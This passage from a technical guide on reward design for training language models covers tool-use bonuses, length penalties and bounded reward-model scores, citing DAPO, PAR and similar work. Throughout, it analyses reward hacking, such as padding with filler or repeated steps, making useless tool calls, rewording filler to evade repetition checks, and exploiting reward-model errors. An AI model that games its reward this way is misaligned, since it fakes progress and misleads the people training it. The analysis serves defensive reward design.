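so f must be less than one third. *LexiHorizon*'s 0.15 passes easily. Its full bonus on a correct answer is 0.135, while one grade is worth 0.225. But the cap and the slope together set the size, so raising the cap alone also raises f. At 0.005 per call, a cap of 67 calls or more would break the rule. A designer who wants to double the cap without changing the size has to halve the slope.

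This rule protects the ranking of individual answers and says little about average accuracy. For that, the designer can decide how much accuracy the bonus may cost. If the largest acceptable loss is a fraction L of the model's accuracy, then

f = L/(1 − L)

For a relative accuracy loss of at most 5%, such as a fall from 60% to 57%, f is 0.053, or about 0.009 per search over six searches. If this is too little to outweigh the reward the model loses by searching, the number of searches will not rise, and the designer has to accept a larger loss of accuracy, reduce the reward lost per search or drop the bonus. Under group normalisation, even a bonus this small can dominate the training signal in groups where every answer has the same grade, so the 5% limit applies to the reward being maximised but may not hold throughout training.

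The gate is easy to write, since it just multiplies the bonus by the grade. Whether it works depends on how often the untrained model earns a grade above zero. If 2% of attempts score above zero, only about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one such attempt, and the gated bonus has no effect in the rest. One remedy is to train on worked examples first, which Dariani and colleagues found helped their model at least as much as reinforcement learning did. Another is a first stage that rewards searching directly, as in *R1-Searcher*.

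The last step is to find the easiest way to reach the cap. In *LexiHorizon*'s formula, n counts calls to any of four tools, one of which runs Python code, so thirty one-line programs would earn the same bonus as thirty searches. Repeating the same content would lower the reward if the repetition penalty detected it, because each detected repetition subtracts 0.05 and a call on a correct answer adds 0.0045. Thirty useless queries with slightly different wording might avoid the penalty. *LexiHorizon* does not report that its model did either, but the formula would have rewarded both.

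The legal model's easiest way to earn the bonus is probably to reword one query six times. The designer could count only searches that return a document the model has not yet seen. The model could then most easily earn the bonus with six queries on unrelated subjects, which are harder to mistake for research but no more useful. Counting only documents that the answer relies on would prevent this too, but a judge would have to decide which documents those are. If the judge is easy to fool, it may be better to count unseen documents and make the bonus smaller.

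## Setting thresholds and decay in rewards for length

A program can easily count a response's length, and a trained model can make responses too long by padding them or too short by dropping its reasoning. Designers have therefore tried many reward functions for length. These functions differ mainly in where they slope, because where a function is flat, making a response longer or shorter doesn't change its reward.

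Here x is the length of a response, T is a threshold, and d = max(0, x − T) is the excess over the threshold. The constants k and s set the steepness. If length affects nothing else, the main shapes work as follows.

| Shape | Reward | Where it leaves the length |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 if x ≤ T, otherwise 0 | Anywhere up to T, or stuck far above it |
| Flat top, sloping side | −k·d | At T or a little below, if it started above |
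| Linear | −k·x | As short as possible |
| Exponential | e^(−d/s) | As for the sloping side, but the pull fades far above T |
| Cosine | Half a wave between two set values | At whichever end pays more |

A step reward is constant on each side of its threshold. If all eight responses to a prompt are over the threshold, they all earn 0, so training cannot favour a 5,000-token response over a 9,000-token one. Gradual decay fixes this. Exponential decay is steepest just past the threshold and then levels out, while cosine decay is flat at both ends and steepest halfway.

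Longer reasoning often improves answers. When it does, the length settles where the accuracy gained from one more token just offsets the reward lost. The earlier resting-point formula describes the same kind of balance.

### DAPO's penalty for overlong answers

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a flat top with one sloping side. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus a length penalty:

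- 0 if x ≤ L_max − L_cache
- (L_max − L_cache − x)/L_cache if x is between L_max − L_cache and L_max
- −1 if x > L_max

L_max is the limit and L_cache is the width of the window in which the penalty grows. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and a window of 4,096, the threshold is also 4,096:

| Length | 500 | 4,096 | 5,120 | 6,144 | 8,192 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

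This term doesn't favor shorter responses once they are below the threshold, since 500 tokens and 4,000 tokens both get 0. *DAPO* also has no KL penalty to pull the model back towards its original lengths, so any pressure on length below the threshold has to come from the correctness reward.

The penalty is flat again past the limit. Responses of 9,000 and 15,000 tokens both lose 1, and if every response to a prompt is that long, subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty. *DAPO* sets a limit of 20,480 tokens with a window of 4,096 and stops generation at the limit, so no response can exceed it. If a designer copies the formula but allows longer generation, all responses past the limit receive the same penalty, and a model that starts with responses that long may not learn to shorten them.

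Inside the window, each token lowers the reward by 1/4,096. A right answer scores 2 more than a wrong one of the same length, so another 100 tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of being right by at least 1.2 percentage points. Even with the penalty, a wrong answer never scores above a right one, because a right answer at the limit still scores 0 and a short wrong one scores −1.

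The full recipe discards prompts on which all 16 sampled answers are right or all are wrong, so only mixed groups remain. Suppose one right answer runs to 6,144 tokens under the settings in the table and the other 15 stay below the threshold. GRPO's normalisation then gives these advantages:

| The other 15 answers | Long right answer | Each short right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 right, 8 wrong | +0.54 | +1.06 |
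| 14 right, 1 wrong | −0.70 | +0.32 |

Training still reinforces the long answer at about half strength on the harder question, but discourages it on the easier one. A designer would usually want this, since easy questions need less reasoning.

Adding the penalty raised the score on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, from 38 to 41, a gain of about one problem. An earlier change to the same recipe gained twice as much, raising the score from 30 to 36. The starting version punished every answer that the length limit cut off, even if its reasoning was sound, and the change left those answers out of the update. The developers added their changes one after another, so each gain may depend on the order.

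### A bounded reward that paid for filler

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the cosine shape in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long worked solutions, then trained it with PPO on 7,500 competition problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, responses grew until they hit the context window of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell because many responses never finished.

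Their replacement depends on both correctness and length:

r(x) = r_L + ½(r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πx/L_max))

Here r₀ is the reward at length 0 and r_L the reward at the limit. (Anyone copying the formula from the paper's appendix should check the order of these two values, which comes out reversed if read literally.) For a right answer the reward falls from 2 to 1, which favours brevity. For a wrong answer it rises from −10 to 0, to encourage more thinking when the model is likely to fail. A response that reaches the limit gets −10 either way. With a limit of 14,336 tokens, the values are:

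| Length | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 14,336 | −10 | −10 |

The cosine reward made length and training accuracy much steadier and improved the benchmark results. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, a word Yeo and colleagues use as a sign that the model is trying another approach.

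No response could ever earn more than 2, so the ceiling worked. The slope underneath it caused the trouble. Suppose the model is right with probability p whatever the length, and let g = ½(1 + cos(πx/L_max)), which falls from 1 to 0 as the response grows. Short of the limit, the average reward is

p(1 + g) − 10(1 − p)g = p + (11p − 10)g

If p is below 10/11, or about 91%, a smaller g means a higher reward, so even filler increases it. At p = 20%, the average reward is −6.5 with 3,584 tokens and −0.9 with 10,752. Raising accuracy to 60% at the shorter length would bring it only to −2.3, so the formula rewards tripling the length with filler more than tripling the accuracy. This fits Yeo and colleagues' observation that the pressure to lengthen, and the repetition, grew when accuracy was low.

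They then subtracted 0.05 for every token in a 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the response. At its steepest, the cosine adds about 0.0011 to a wrong answer's reward for each extra token, so the penalty for a repeated token is about 45 times the most reward it can add. Responses became shorter and benchmark results improved. The check detects only exact repeats, so a model that reworded its filler would avoid the penalty.

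The penalty worked better when it fell mainly on the repetition. PPO can discount a reward, so that tokens written long before it receive less of the credit or blame. Discounting the repetition penalty by 0.1% per token raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 55.7% to 58.0%. But discounting the correctness reward by 1% per token cut accuracy from 57.8% to 47.9%, below the 50.4% that the model scored before reinforcement learning. This was probably because useful early steps then received almost no credit.

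Whether the reward rose or fell with length mattered even with the repetition penalty in place. When the reward for a right answer rose from 0 to 10 with length, and wrong answers earned 0, responses grew extremely fast and often failed to finish. Yeo and colleagues also found that a lower reward for right answers led to longer responses. They interpret this as risk aversion, since the model needs more confidence before answering is worthwhile. In the simple average above, raising the reward for every right answer by the same amount leaves the slope unchanged. The effect may instead come from the length limit, because a response that exceeds it loses more reward when a right answer is worth more.

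### Binary, plateau, linear and exponential rewards compared

Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025), in the conference proceedings *Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems*, changed the shape of a reward that depended only on length and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained two models with about a billion parameters each to summarise news articles at a requested length. The requests were for exactly, about, within or more than a given length, or for a length between two numbers. English targets ranged from 50 to 150 words, and Japanese targets were in characters.

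For a request to stay within 100 words, the four rewards are:

| Words written | Binary | Plateau | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | −20 | 0.82 |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 0 | −50 | −50 | 0.61 |

The plateau reward is the flat top with a sloping side. The linear and exponential versions also slope inside the allowed range, so that a 50-word summary earns less than a 95-word one. After training, the models met the length request this often:

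| Reward | Llama, English | Llama, Japanese | Gemma, English | Gemma, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 28.9% |
| Binary | 49.9% | 28.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| Plateau | 70.5% | 54.1% | 57.1% | 40.1% |
| Linear | 59.6% | 49.0% | 56.6% | 40.2% |
| Exponential | 61.2% | 50.2% | 57.4% | 43.4% |

The binary reward did worst, and in Japanese it did not help at all. The reason may be that the model succeeded too rarely, at least on requests for an exact length. The untrained Llama model hit the exact English word count 0.5% of the time, so about 98% of groups of four would contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them about such requests. Training with the binary reward reduced its average miss on these requests only from 37 words to 25, while the other three rewards reduced it to between 5.6 and 6.7.

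The other important difference is between the plateau and the two rewards that slope inside the range. It shows most clearly in Llama's English summaries when the request was to stay within a limit:

| Reward | Within the limit | Average shortfall below 90% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 99.0% | 33 words |
| Plateau | 96.5% | 19 words |
| Linear | 56.5% | 0.2 words |
| Exponential | 61.5% | 0.4 words |

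The paper does not report the shortfalls, but they follow from its published scores. With the plateau reward, the model stayed within the limit and often stopped well short of it, as expected where the reward is flat. The linear and exponential rewards moved summaries up to the limit and over it, typically by about five words. One word over the limit lowers the exponential reward by only 0.01, so a model that cannot count exactly writes some summaries under the limit and some over it.

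Fujikoshi and Okadome favour the exponential because it balances staying within the limit against using the available space. A designer with a strict limit should probably choose the plateau, or add a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit, which they did not test.

They credit the exponential reward's better results to its tolerance of extreme lengths. In these runs the exponential and linear rewards were nearly equivalent, because GRPO removes differences of scale. If four summaries are 0, 10, 20 and 30 words over the limit, the linear reward gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the exponential gives +1.39, +0.40, −0.49 and −1.30. These advantages would differ more if one summary were several hundred words too long, but the generation limit of 256 tokens prevented that. With one training run per setting, small differences, such as 57.4% against 57.1% for Gemma in English,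 mean little.

Meeting the length request did not make the summaries better. On the English articles, scores from a judge model fell slightly, from 17.8 out of 20 for the untrained Llama model to between 17.0 and 17.2 with the plateau, linear and exponential rewards. Fujikoshi and Okadome also read the summaries and found more specific detail and more invented detail. One 56-word summary met its 60-word limit but included an age for a dead woman that was not in the article, and a false claim that her family was appealing against a verdict, when it was the convicted men who could appeal.

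### A minimum length the model cannot reach honestly

When designers need longer responses, a minimum length can fail in a different way. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small vision-language models to answer questions about charts and explain their reasoning. A response earned a reward of 1 if it was between 150 and 400 tokens long and 0 otherwise. A correct answer also earned 1, so a model could gain as much from keeping its response within that range as from answering correctly.

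Small models that seldom write out their reasoning had to produce much longer responses right away to earn the length reward. Some padded their responses with line breaks or repeated the same step. The length reward stayed high, but training could collapse and never recover.

Sinha and colleagues changed the length reward to have two thresholds, giving 0.5 from 100 tokens and the full 1.0 above 150, so that a slightly longer explanation would earn part of the reward. They also withheld the length reward from responses with more than five line breaks in a row.

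The lower step helps only if some sampled responses can reach it. If a model typically writes 80 tokens, 100 is probably within its normal variation but 150 may not be, so the first responses to reach 150 are more likely to contain filler. Stacking does not remove the incentive to pad, because 100 empty tokens get the same reward as 100 useful ones. The line-break check blocks one kind of padding but not repeated steps. All the GRPO-trained models in the paper's main results have a length reward, so those results do not show how much either change contributed.

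The advantage formula in *Chart-RVR* also limits the influence of length, because its divisor is never less than 1. If four responses differ only in length, and two earn 0.5 while two earn 1.0, their advantages are ±0.25. Without that minimum, they would be ±1.

### How steep the decay should be

*AffectGPT-RL*, the emotion-naming system whose lists grew until its developers penalised them, compared three rates of decay. Each penalty multiplies the accuracy reward by a factor that depends on n, the number of emotion words in the answer, and m, the number in the reference. The factor is 1 up to n = m and falls after that. With four reference words, the factors are:

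| Words in the answer | 1/(n − m + 1) | m/n | log m / log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Under the steepest penalty, adding a fifth word raises the reward only if it doubles the accuracy score. The score has to rise by 25% under the middle penalty and by 16% under the shallowest.

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, but the steepest also made the reward deteriorate during training. Test scores hardly differed, averaging 67.7 for the steepest, 68.1 for the middle one and 68.0 for the shallowest over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3. A single run without any penalty scored 68.4, so the shorter lists may have slightly reduced accuracy. The developers prefer the two gentler penalties, which seems right, since the steepest had no advantage over them to offset the deterioration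 in reward.

The logarithmic penalty is the harshest of the three when the reference contains one word, although it looks the gentlest in the table. In that case, log m is 0, so an answer with two words earns nothing. A designer who reuses this penalty should compute the factor at the smallest reference length as well as at a typical one.

### When the limit hides the excess

A limit on output length can hide the growth it is meant to prevent. In *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites search queries for a short-video service, using the video the person has just watched as context. They retrain it every week. The reward compares a rewrite's relevance to the videos people clicked with its relevance to those they ignored, and clips the result to a fixed range.

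The model learned to raise this reward by becoming more verbose. Measures based on reward would have shown continued improvement, but an automatic check detected the change because it also tracks response length and how often the model ends a rewrite by itself.

The original reward had no term for length, and generation cut off any rewrite that reached the limit. Two rewrites with the same text get the same reward, even if one was complete and the other would have continued. A model can therefore lose its tendency to stop without losing reward. The length curve also gives little warning, because recorded lengths can't exceed the limit, and the curve flattens there however much more the model would have written.

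The repair multiplies the base reward by two factors:

r = r_base × min(L_target/L, 1)^λ × β_cut^c

L is the length of the rewrite, L_target is the longest length that carries no penalty, and c is 1 if the limit cut the rewrite off and 0 if the model stopped by itself. The length factor penalizes verbose rewrites even when they fit under the limit. The cut-off factor restores the difference in reward between rewrites that finish and rewrites that run out of room. With illustrative values of λ = 0.1, β_cut = 0.9 and L_target = 16 tokens, a finished rewrite of 32 tokens keeps 93% of its reward, and one cut off at 32 tokens keeps 84%.

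Wen and colleagues deliberately kept both penalties mild. They argue that a single long rewrite then loses little, while the losses add up sharply if the model's whole output drifts towards verbosity. This is only partly true of the training signal, because training mostly compares rewrites of the same query, taking the two best and the two worst. If every sample is equally long and cut off, the penalties multiply all their scores by the same factor and their ranking does not change.

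The method can also correct such a drift by using the person's original query as the preferred training example when it outscores every rewrite by a set margin. Original queries are usually short, so the penalties make this more likely as the rewrites grow. An algorithm that compares only sampled responses lacks this safeguard, so its designer should introduce the penalty while some samples are still short.

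### Placing the threshold and the slope

A designer who wants to limit the length of a mathematics model's reasoning can start by measuring the length of its right answers, separately for easy and hard questions. If 95% of right answers to hard questions are under 6,000 tokens, a threshold of 6,000 leaves nearly all useful reasoning unpenalized. The average length over all questions would be a poor guide because easy questions lower it.

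A larger context window does not always help. Yeo and colleagues trained models with windows of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on the same number of samples, and the model with 8,000 did best. They suspect that a model needs more training to use a larger window.

The width of the window sets the price of a token. With a maximum penalty of 1 and a gap of 2 between right and wrong answers, as in *DAPO*, 100 extra tokens must raise accuracy by at least this much to pay off:

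| Window | Accuracy gain needed per 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 9.8 percentage points |
| 4,096 tokens | 1.2 percentage points |
| 16,384 tokens | 0.3 percentage points |

A 512-token window is almost a hard cutoff, because reasoning rarely improves that fast. The window should also be at least as wide as the usual spread of lengths within a group, so that long responses of different lengths receive different penalties during training. Generation should stop where the window ends.

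As with a tool bonus, the designer should then look for the easiest way to earn the reward. Under an upper limit, that may be to drop the reasoning, which a correctness reward discourages only on questions where reasoning helps. Under a minimum length, it is usually to add filler. Lowering the term's weight on a schedule doesn't fix a badly placed threshold, because the reward still slopes over the same range of lengths, only less steeply.

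For an upper limit, the common mistakes have these symptoms:

| Mistake | Symptom in training | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold too low | Length drops and accuracy falls with it, mostly on hard questions | Raise the threshold above the length of right answers to hard questions |
| Threshold too high | The penalty is zero for almost every response, and length grows as if there were no penalty | Lower it until some responses in many groups cross it |
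| Decay too steep | The reward drops or becomes unstable, and right answers just past the threshold get negative advantages | Widen the window or use a gentler curve |
| Decay too shallow | Length settles well past the threshold, and the average penalty stays above zero | Narrow the window, or add a fixed loss at the threshold if the limit is strict |

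## Bounding the score of a learned reward model

A program can't count qualities like helpfulness the way it counts tokens or tool calls, so designers usually train a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score whole responses. They then train the language model to raise this score, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score mixes quality with the reward model's errors, so any ceiling has to apply to the whole score.

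Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores gives the probability that people prefer one response to the other:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If one response scores 1.4 points higher than another, the model predicts an 80% chance that it is preferred. A lead of 3 points raises this to 95%, and a lead of 7 to 99.9%. The scores have no upper limit, and only differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt would not change any predictions.

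### Holding each score at a target

One early approach left the score unchanged and tried to stop training when it reached the right value. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real one, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as the true reward, instead of human ratings.

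They first trained on one reward at a time with PPO and no KL penalty. In both cases the true reward rose and then fell. They call the proxy score at that peak the "proxy point". The two rewards are correlated, so training on one also moves the other, and the best pair of scores differed from the two peaks found separately.

The paper's best-performing method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while requiring each average score to equal its proxy point. Training raises a score's weight while its average is below the proxy point and lowers the weight while the average is above. The weight can become negative, so the method can reward the model for lowering a score that has overshot, whereas a cap only stops rewarding further increases.

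This method reached a higher final true reward than PPO with fixed weights, and it was more stable when Moskovitz and colleagues trained both for three times as long. But it needs accurate targets. When the targets were 10% too low, the true reward rose faster at first but levelled off lower. Training with targets 10% too high pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. Finding the targets took ten training runs and repeated measurements of the true reward. A variant that searched for them within a single, longer run still had to measure the true reward repeatedly.

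*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested the method with a reward model built on a large language model. The original version used tanh, an S-shaped curve, to keep the weights between −1 and 1. The paper found that tanh kept the weights high for too long after a score had reached its target, so it used a hard limit instead.

### A ceiling without a floor

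Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, changed the score itself. They call a response good if people would prefer it to some reference response. Ideally, they argue, training should multiply each response's original probability by its probability of being good. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the original probability by e^(reward/β), so with β = 1 the two match if the reward is

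u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the reference response. The transformed reward approaches 0 from below and never exceeds it.

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With the raw score and β = 1, training to the optimum multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10. With the transformed score, the factor is 1.01. A reward model probably can't tell two such responses apart reliably, so the tenfold shift would mostly amplify noise.

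Well below the reference, the curve is almost a straight line, so the incentive to improve poor responses stays nearly at full strength. The transformation also helps when a designer adds several scores together. If one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other, their raw scores add up to the same total. With the transformed scores, training makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely relative to the lopsided one.

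Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the transformation with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, and for harmlessness they used a stock refusal. At every KL distance from the starting model, two separate judge models preferred the models trained on the transformed score. These models also relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing, and the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw score, probably because a fixed zero point is too high for some prompts and too low for others.

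The missing floor may be a weakness, since one terrible response can produce a very large negative reward. *LongR* (2026), a method for training models to reason over long texts, uses a different reward with a ceiling of 1 and no floor. In a single comparison, adding a floor at −1 raised the model's overall benchmark score modestly, from 36.23 to 36.98, with small gains in all five subsets.

### Preference as Reward

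Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed a reward with both a ceiling and a floor. They call it Preference as Reward (PAR):

reward = average over m of σ(r − r_ref,m)

Each r_ref,m is the score of a response that the starting model wrote to the same prompt. The reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of how often the new response would beat the starting model's, and it lies between 0 and 1. The default was ten reference responses, but one worked about as well.

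They base this on two principles. The reward should have a bound, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off.

To test the bound, they trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, with PPO for two passes through about 33,000 prompts. In some runs they capped the score r at 5 or another value, and in others they changed the KL coefficient. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but raised the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Lowering the cap had a similar effect.

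This is direct evidence that a hard cap on a learned score can reduce reward hacking. However, capping the raw score at 5 is crude, because the zero point differs between prompts. The model might never reach 5 on one prompt, while on another every response might score above 5 from the start, so the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

For the other principle, Fu and colleagues compared curves of different shapes. Curves applied to the lead over a reference response consistently gave higher win rates than the same curves applied to the raw score. The most informative comparison is with a delayed sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−3(z − 3))), where z is the lead. It has the same floor and ceiling as the ordinary sigmoid but rises later and more steeply. The slopes below are the reward each curve adds per extra point of lead. The raw score always has a slope of 1.

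| Lead over the reference | Predicted preference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid | Delayed sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Training starts at a lead of about 0, where the delayed sigmoid is almost flat, so the model's low early win rates are unsurprising. Later in training, the model began to hack the reward.

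Another of the paper's measurements helps explain the later hacking. The reward model's predicted preferences matched the judge's win rates up to about 80% and became unreliable above that. With the delayed sigmoid, about 99% of the available reward lies above 80%, so the model being trained earns almost nothing until it reaches the range where the reward model is least reliable. With the ordinary sigmoid, a model that starts at 50% can still earn 40% of its remaining reward above 80%. The sigmoid weakens the incentive to exploit the reward model's errors but doesn't remove it.

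### Results after one pass

Fu and colleagues then compared complete methods after one pass through the data. In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores. The win rate is against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of varied instructions, and is corrected for length because judges tend to favour longer answers. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The MT-Bench score is a rating out of 10 for answers in short conversations.

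| Method | Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | r | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardised | (r − μ)/s | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Moving clip | r, clipped to μ ± s | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
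| PAR | σ(r − r_ref), averaged | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

A win rate near zero means the model had stopped producing usable answers. For example, when a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the model trained without reward shaping gave a reply that included "sculpting celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". Three other methods changed the reward model instead of its output. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%, and the other two methods gave 0%.

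The comparison uses the checkpoint at the end of the pass, so it shows how badly each method can end. Stopping the unshaped run earlier would have given a better model. The comparison may also be unfair to the log-sigmoid, because every method used a KL coefficient of 0.005, whereas Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used values from about 0.02 to 0.14 with the log-sigmoid for helpfulness. The models differ, so the coefficients aren't strictly comparable, but a stronger penalty might have helped.

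### Why a moving band may not bound anything

The moving clip did no better than the raw score. Fu and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the band moves with the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of responses lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and for those a higher score still brings the full extra reward. As the model raises its scores, the mean and the ceiling rise too. The share of responses for which a higher score brings more reward therefore stays at about 68%, whereas under a fixed ceiling it would fall towards zero. If the mean were taken over the whole run, the band would lag behind the scores and slow their growth, but it still would not set a final level.

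Min-max scaling also changes during training, and it worked well for one pass. The difference may be that it shrinks the score relative to the KL penalty. If the scores so far have spanned 10 points, each point counts for 0.1, which has the same effect on the optimum as keeping the original scores and raising the KL coefficient from 0.005 to 0.05. Each new highest or lowest score widens the range and strengthens the penalty further. The experiments with the KL coefficient suggest that a stronger penalty would help.

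On this reading, min-max scaling slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because each extra point within the range still adds the same reward. This fits what happened when Fu and colleagues continued for a second pass, where the win rate fell with min-max scaling but stayed high with PAR.

### What holds the sigmoid back

Fu and colleagues support the bound with a theorem about PPO's critic, which has to predict the return, the discounted sum of rewards still to come. The more the returns vary, the harder this is. If the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1, they prove that

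variance of the return ≤ 1/(1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount per token. In their experiments γ is 0.999, so the bound is 1,000,000. It is this loose because the proof allows for a reward close to 1 at every token, which could add up to 1,000.

The sigmoid reward arrives only once, at the last token. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the return does too, ignoring the small KL penalties at each token. By the same rule, a raw score that ranged over 20 points could have a variance of up to 100. The argument for bounding the reward is therefore sound, and much stronger than the theorem suggests. But it can't explain why one bounded curve works better than another, since the delayed sigmoid satisfies the same bound. The measured critic loss is better evidence, since it was much steadier with PAR than with the raw score.

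The KL penalty does not explain why PAR settles either. The maximum reward of 1 is 200 times the KL coefficient of 0.005, and in the earlier calculation a ratio of 10 was enough for a rare behaviour to take over. If most responses have a predicted preference of 80%, and one in a billion exploits the reward model and reaches 99%, the difference of 0.19 is still 38 times the coefficient. At the optimum, the exploit would therefore account for practically every response.

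Training evidently did not get that far in two passes. The settling must come mostly from the sigmoid's shrinking slope and the run's limited length. Under a sigmoid, the score can keep growing logarithmically, and Fu and colleagues describe PAR as delaying reward hacking.

Their version of PPO also rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which would undo part of the slowing if every response in a batch were close to the ceiling. But a typical batch probably contains some prompts on which the model still does poorly, and these dominate the update because the sigmoid is steeper at lower scores. The KL penalty also stays the same size while the differences in reward shrink, so it has more influence as the scores approach the ceiling.

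### Where PAR adds little

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between PAR and the raw score on four models, using different conversations and a different judge. Under PPO, the raw score led to reward hacking on three of them. On Gemma2-9B the win rate eventually fell to zero, and Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed, while PAR kept its win rate above 60%. On Qwen3-4B, both rewards led to gradual improvement without a collapse.

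PAR's advantage was also smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. Llama 3.1 8B hacked both rewards. Its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with the raw score (84%) than with PAR (81%).

Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of PAR's benefit comes from a more stable critic. Group normalisation probably contributes as well. Suppose five responses to a prompt have leads of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, so that all of them are already above a 95% predicted preference. GRPO gives them these advantages:

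| Lead | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| Sigmoid | −1.88 | −0.17 | +0.49 | +0.73 | +0.82 |

The sigmoid compresses the differences between high scores. The highest-scoring response ends up with a reward only 0.047 above the lowest, but it still gets more than half of its original advantage.

PAR also does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the win rate stays high for longer, which gives the designer more time to stop training, and the levelling of the reward curve can serve as a cue. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the human comparisons without a separate reward model, often did as well or better. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO reached a win rate of about 74%, compared with 62% for GRPO with PAR. These win rates depend on a judge model, but two of the researchers also rated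 200 comparisons themselves. They preferred the trained model in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to the judge's 68.5%.

### An objection to plain capping

A hard cap gives an excellent answer and an acceptable one the same reward if both score above it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* and work out what the best bounded reward would be. Their experiments concern decoding, where the language model's weights stay fixed and a reward model influences the choice of the next token.

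They treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other reacts. The designer assigns each response a reward between 0 and B, and the model then adopts the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The designer wants to maximise the average of a utility U, which need not equal the reward.

If p(y) is the probability of a response under the resulting policy and V is the average utility, then raising the reward r(y) changes V at the rate

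p(y)·(U(y) − V)/β

This is positive for responses that are better than average and negative for those that are worse. The best reward is therefore B for responses whose utility is above a threshold and 0 for those below it. The threshold must equal the average utility that the policy achieves with this reward. A designer can estimate it for each prompt from a few of the original model's responses.

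As a worked example, take B = 2, β = 1 and three kinds of answer.

| Answer | Original share | Utility | Capped reward | Share with cap | Threshold reward | Share with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 0 | 0 | 12% | 0 | 22% |
| Acceptable | 30% | 2 | 2 | 53% | 0 | 13% |
| Excellent | 20% | 4 | 2 | 35% | 2 | 65% |

Average utility is 2.47 with the cap and 2.86 with the threshold reward. The second figure lies between the utilities of the acceptable and the excellent answer, as the theory requires. But the threshold reward also erases the difference between poor and acceptable answers, and the share of poor answers is nearly twice as high as with the cap. A designer who cares more about avoiding poor answers than about average utility might prefer the cap.

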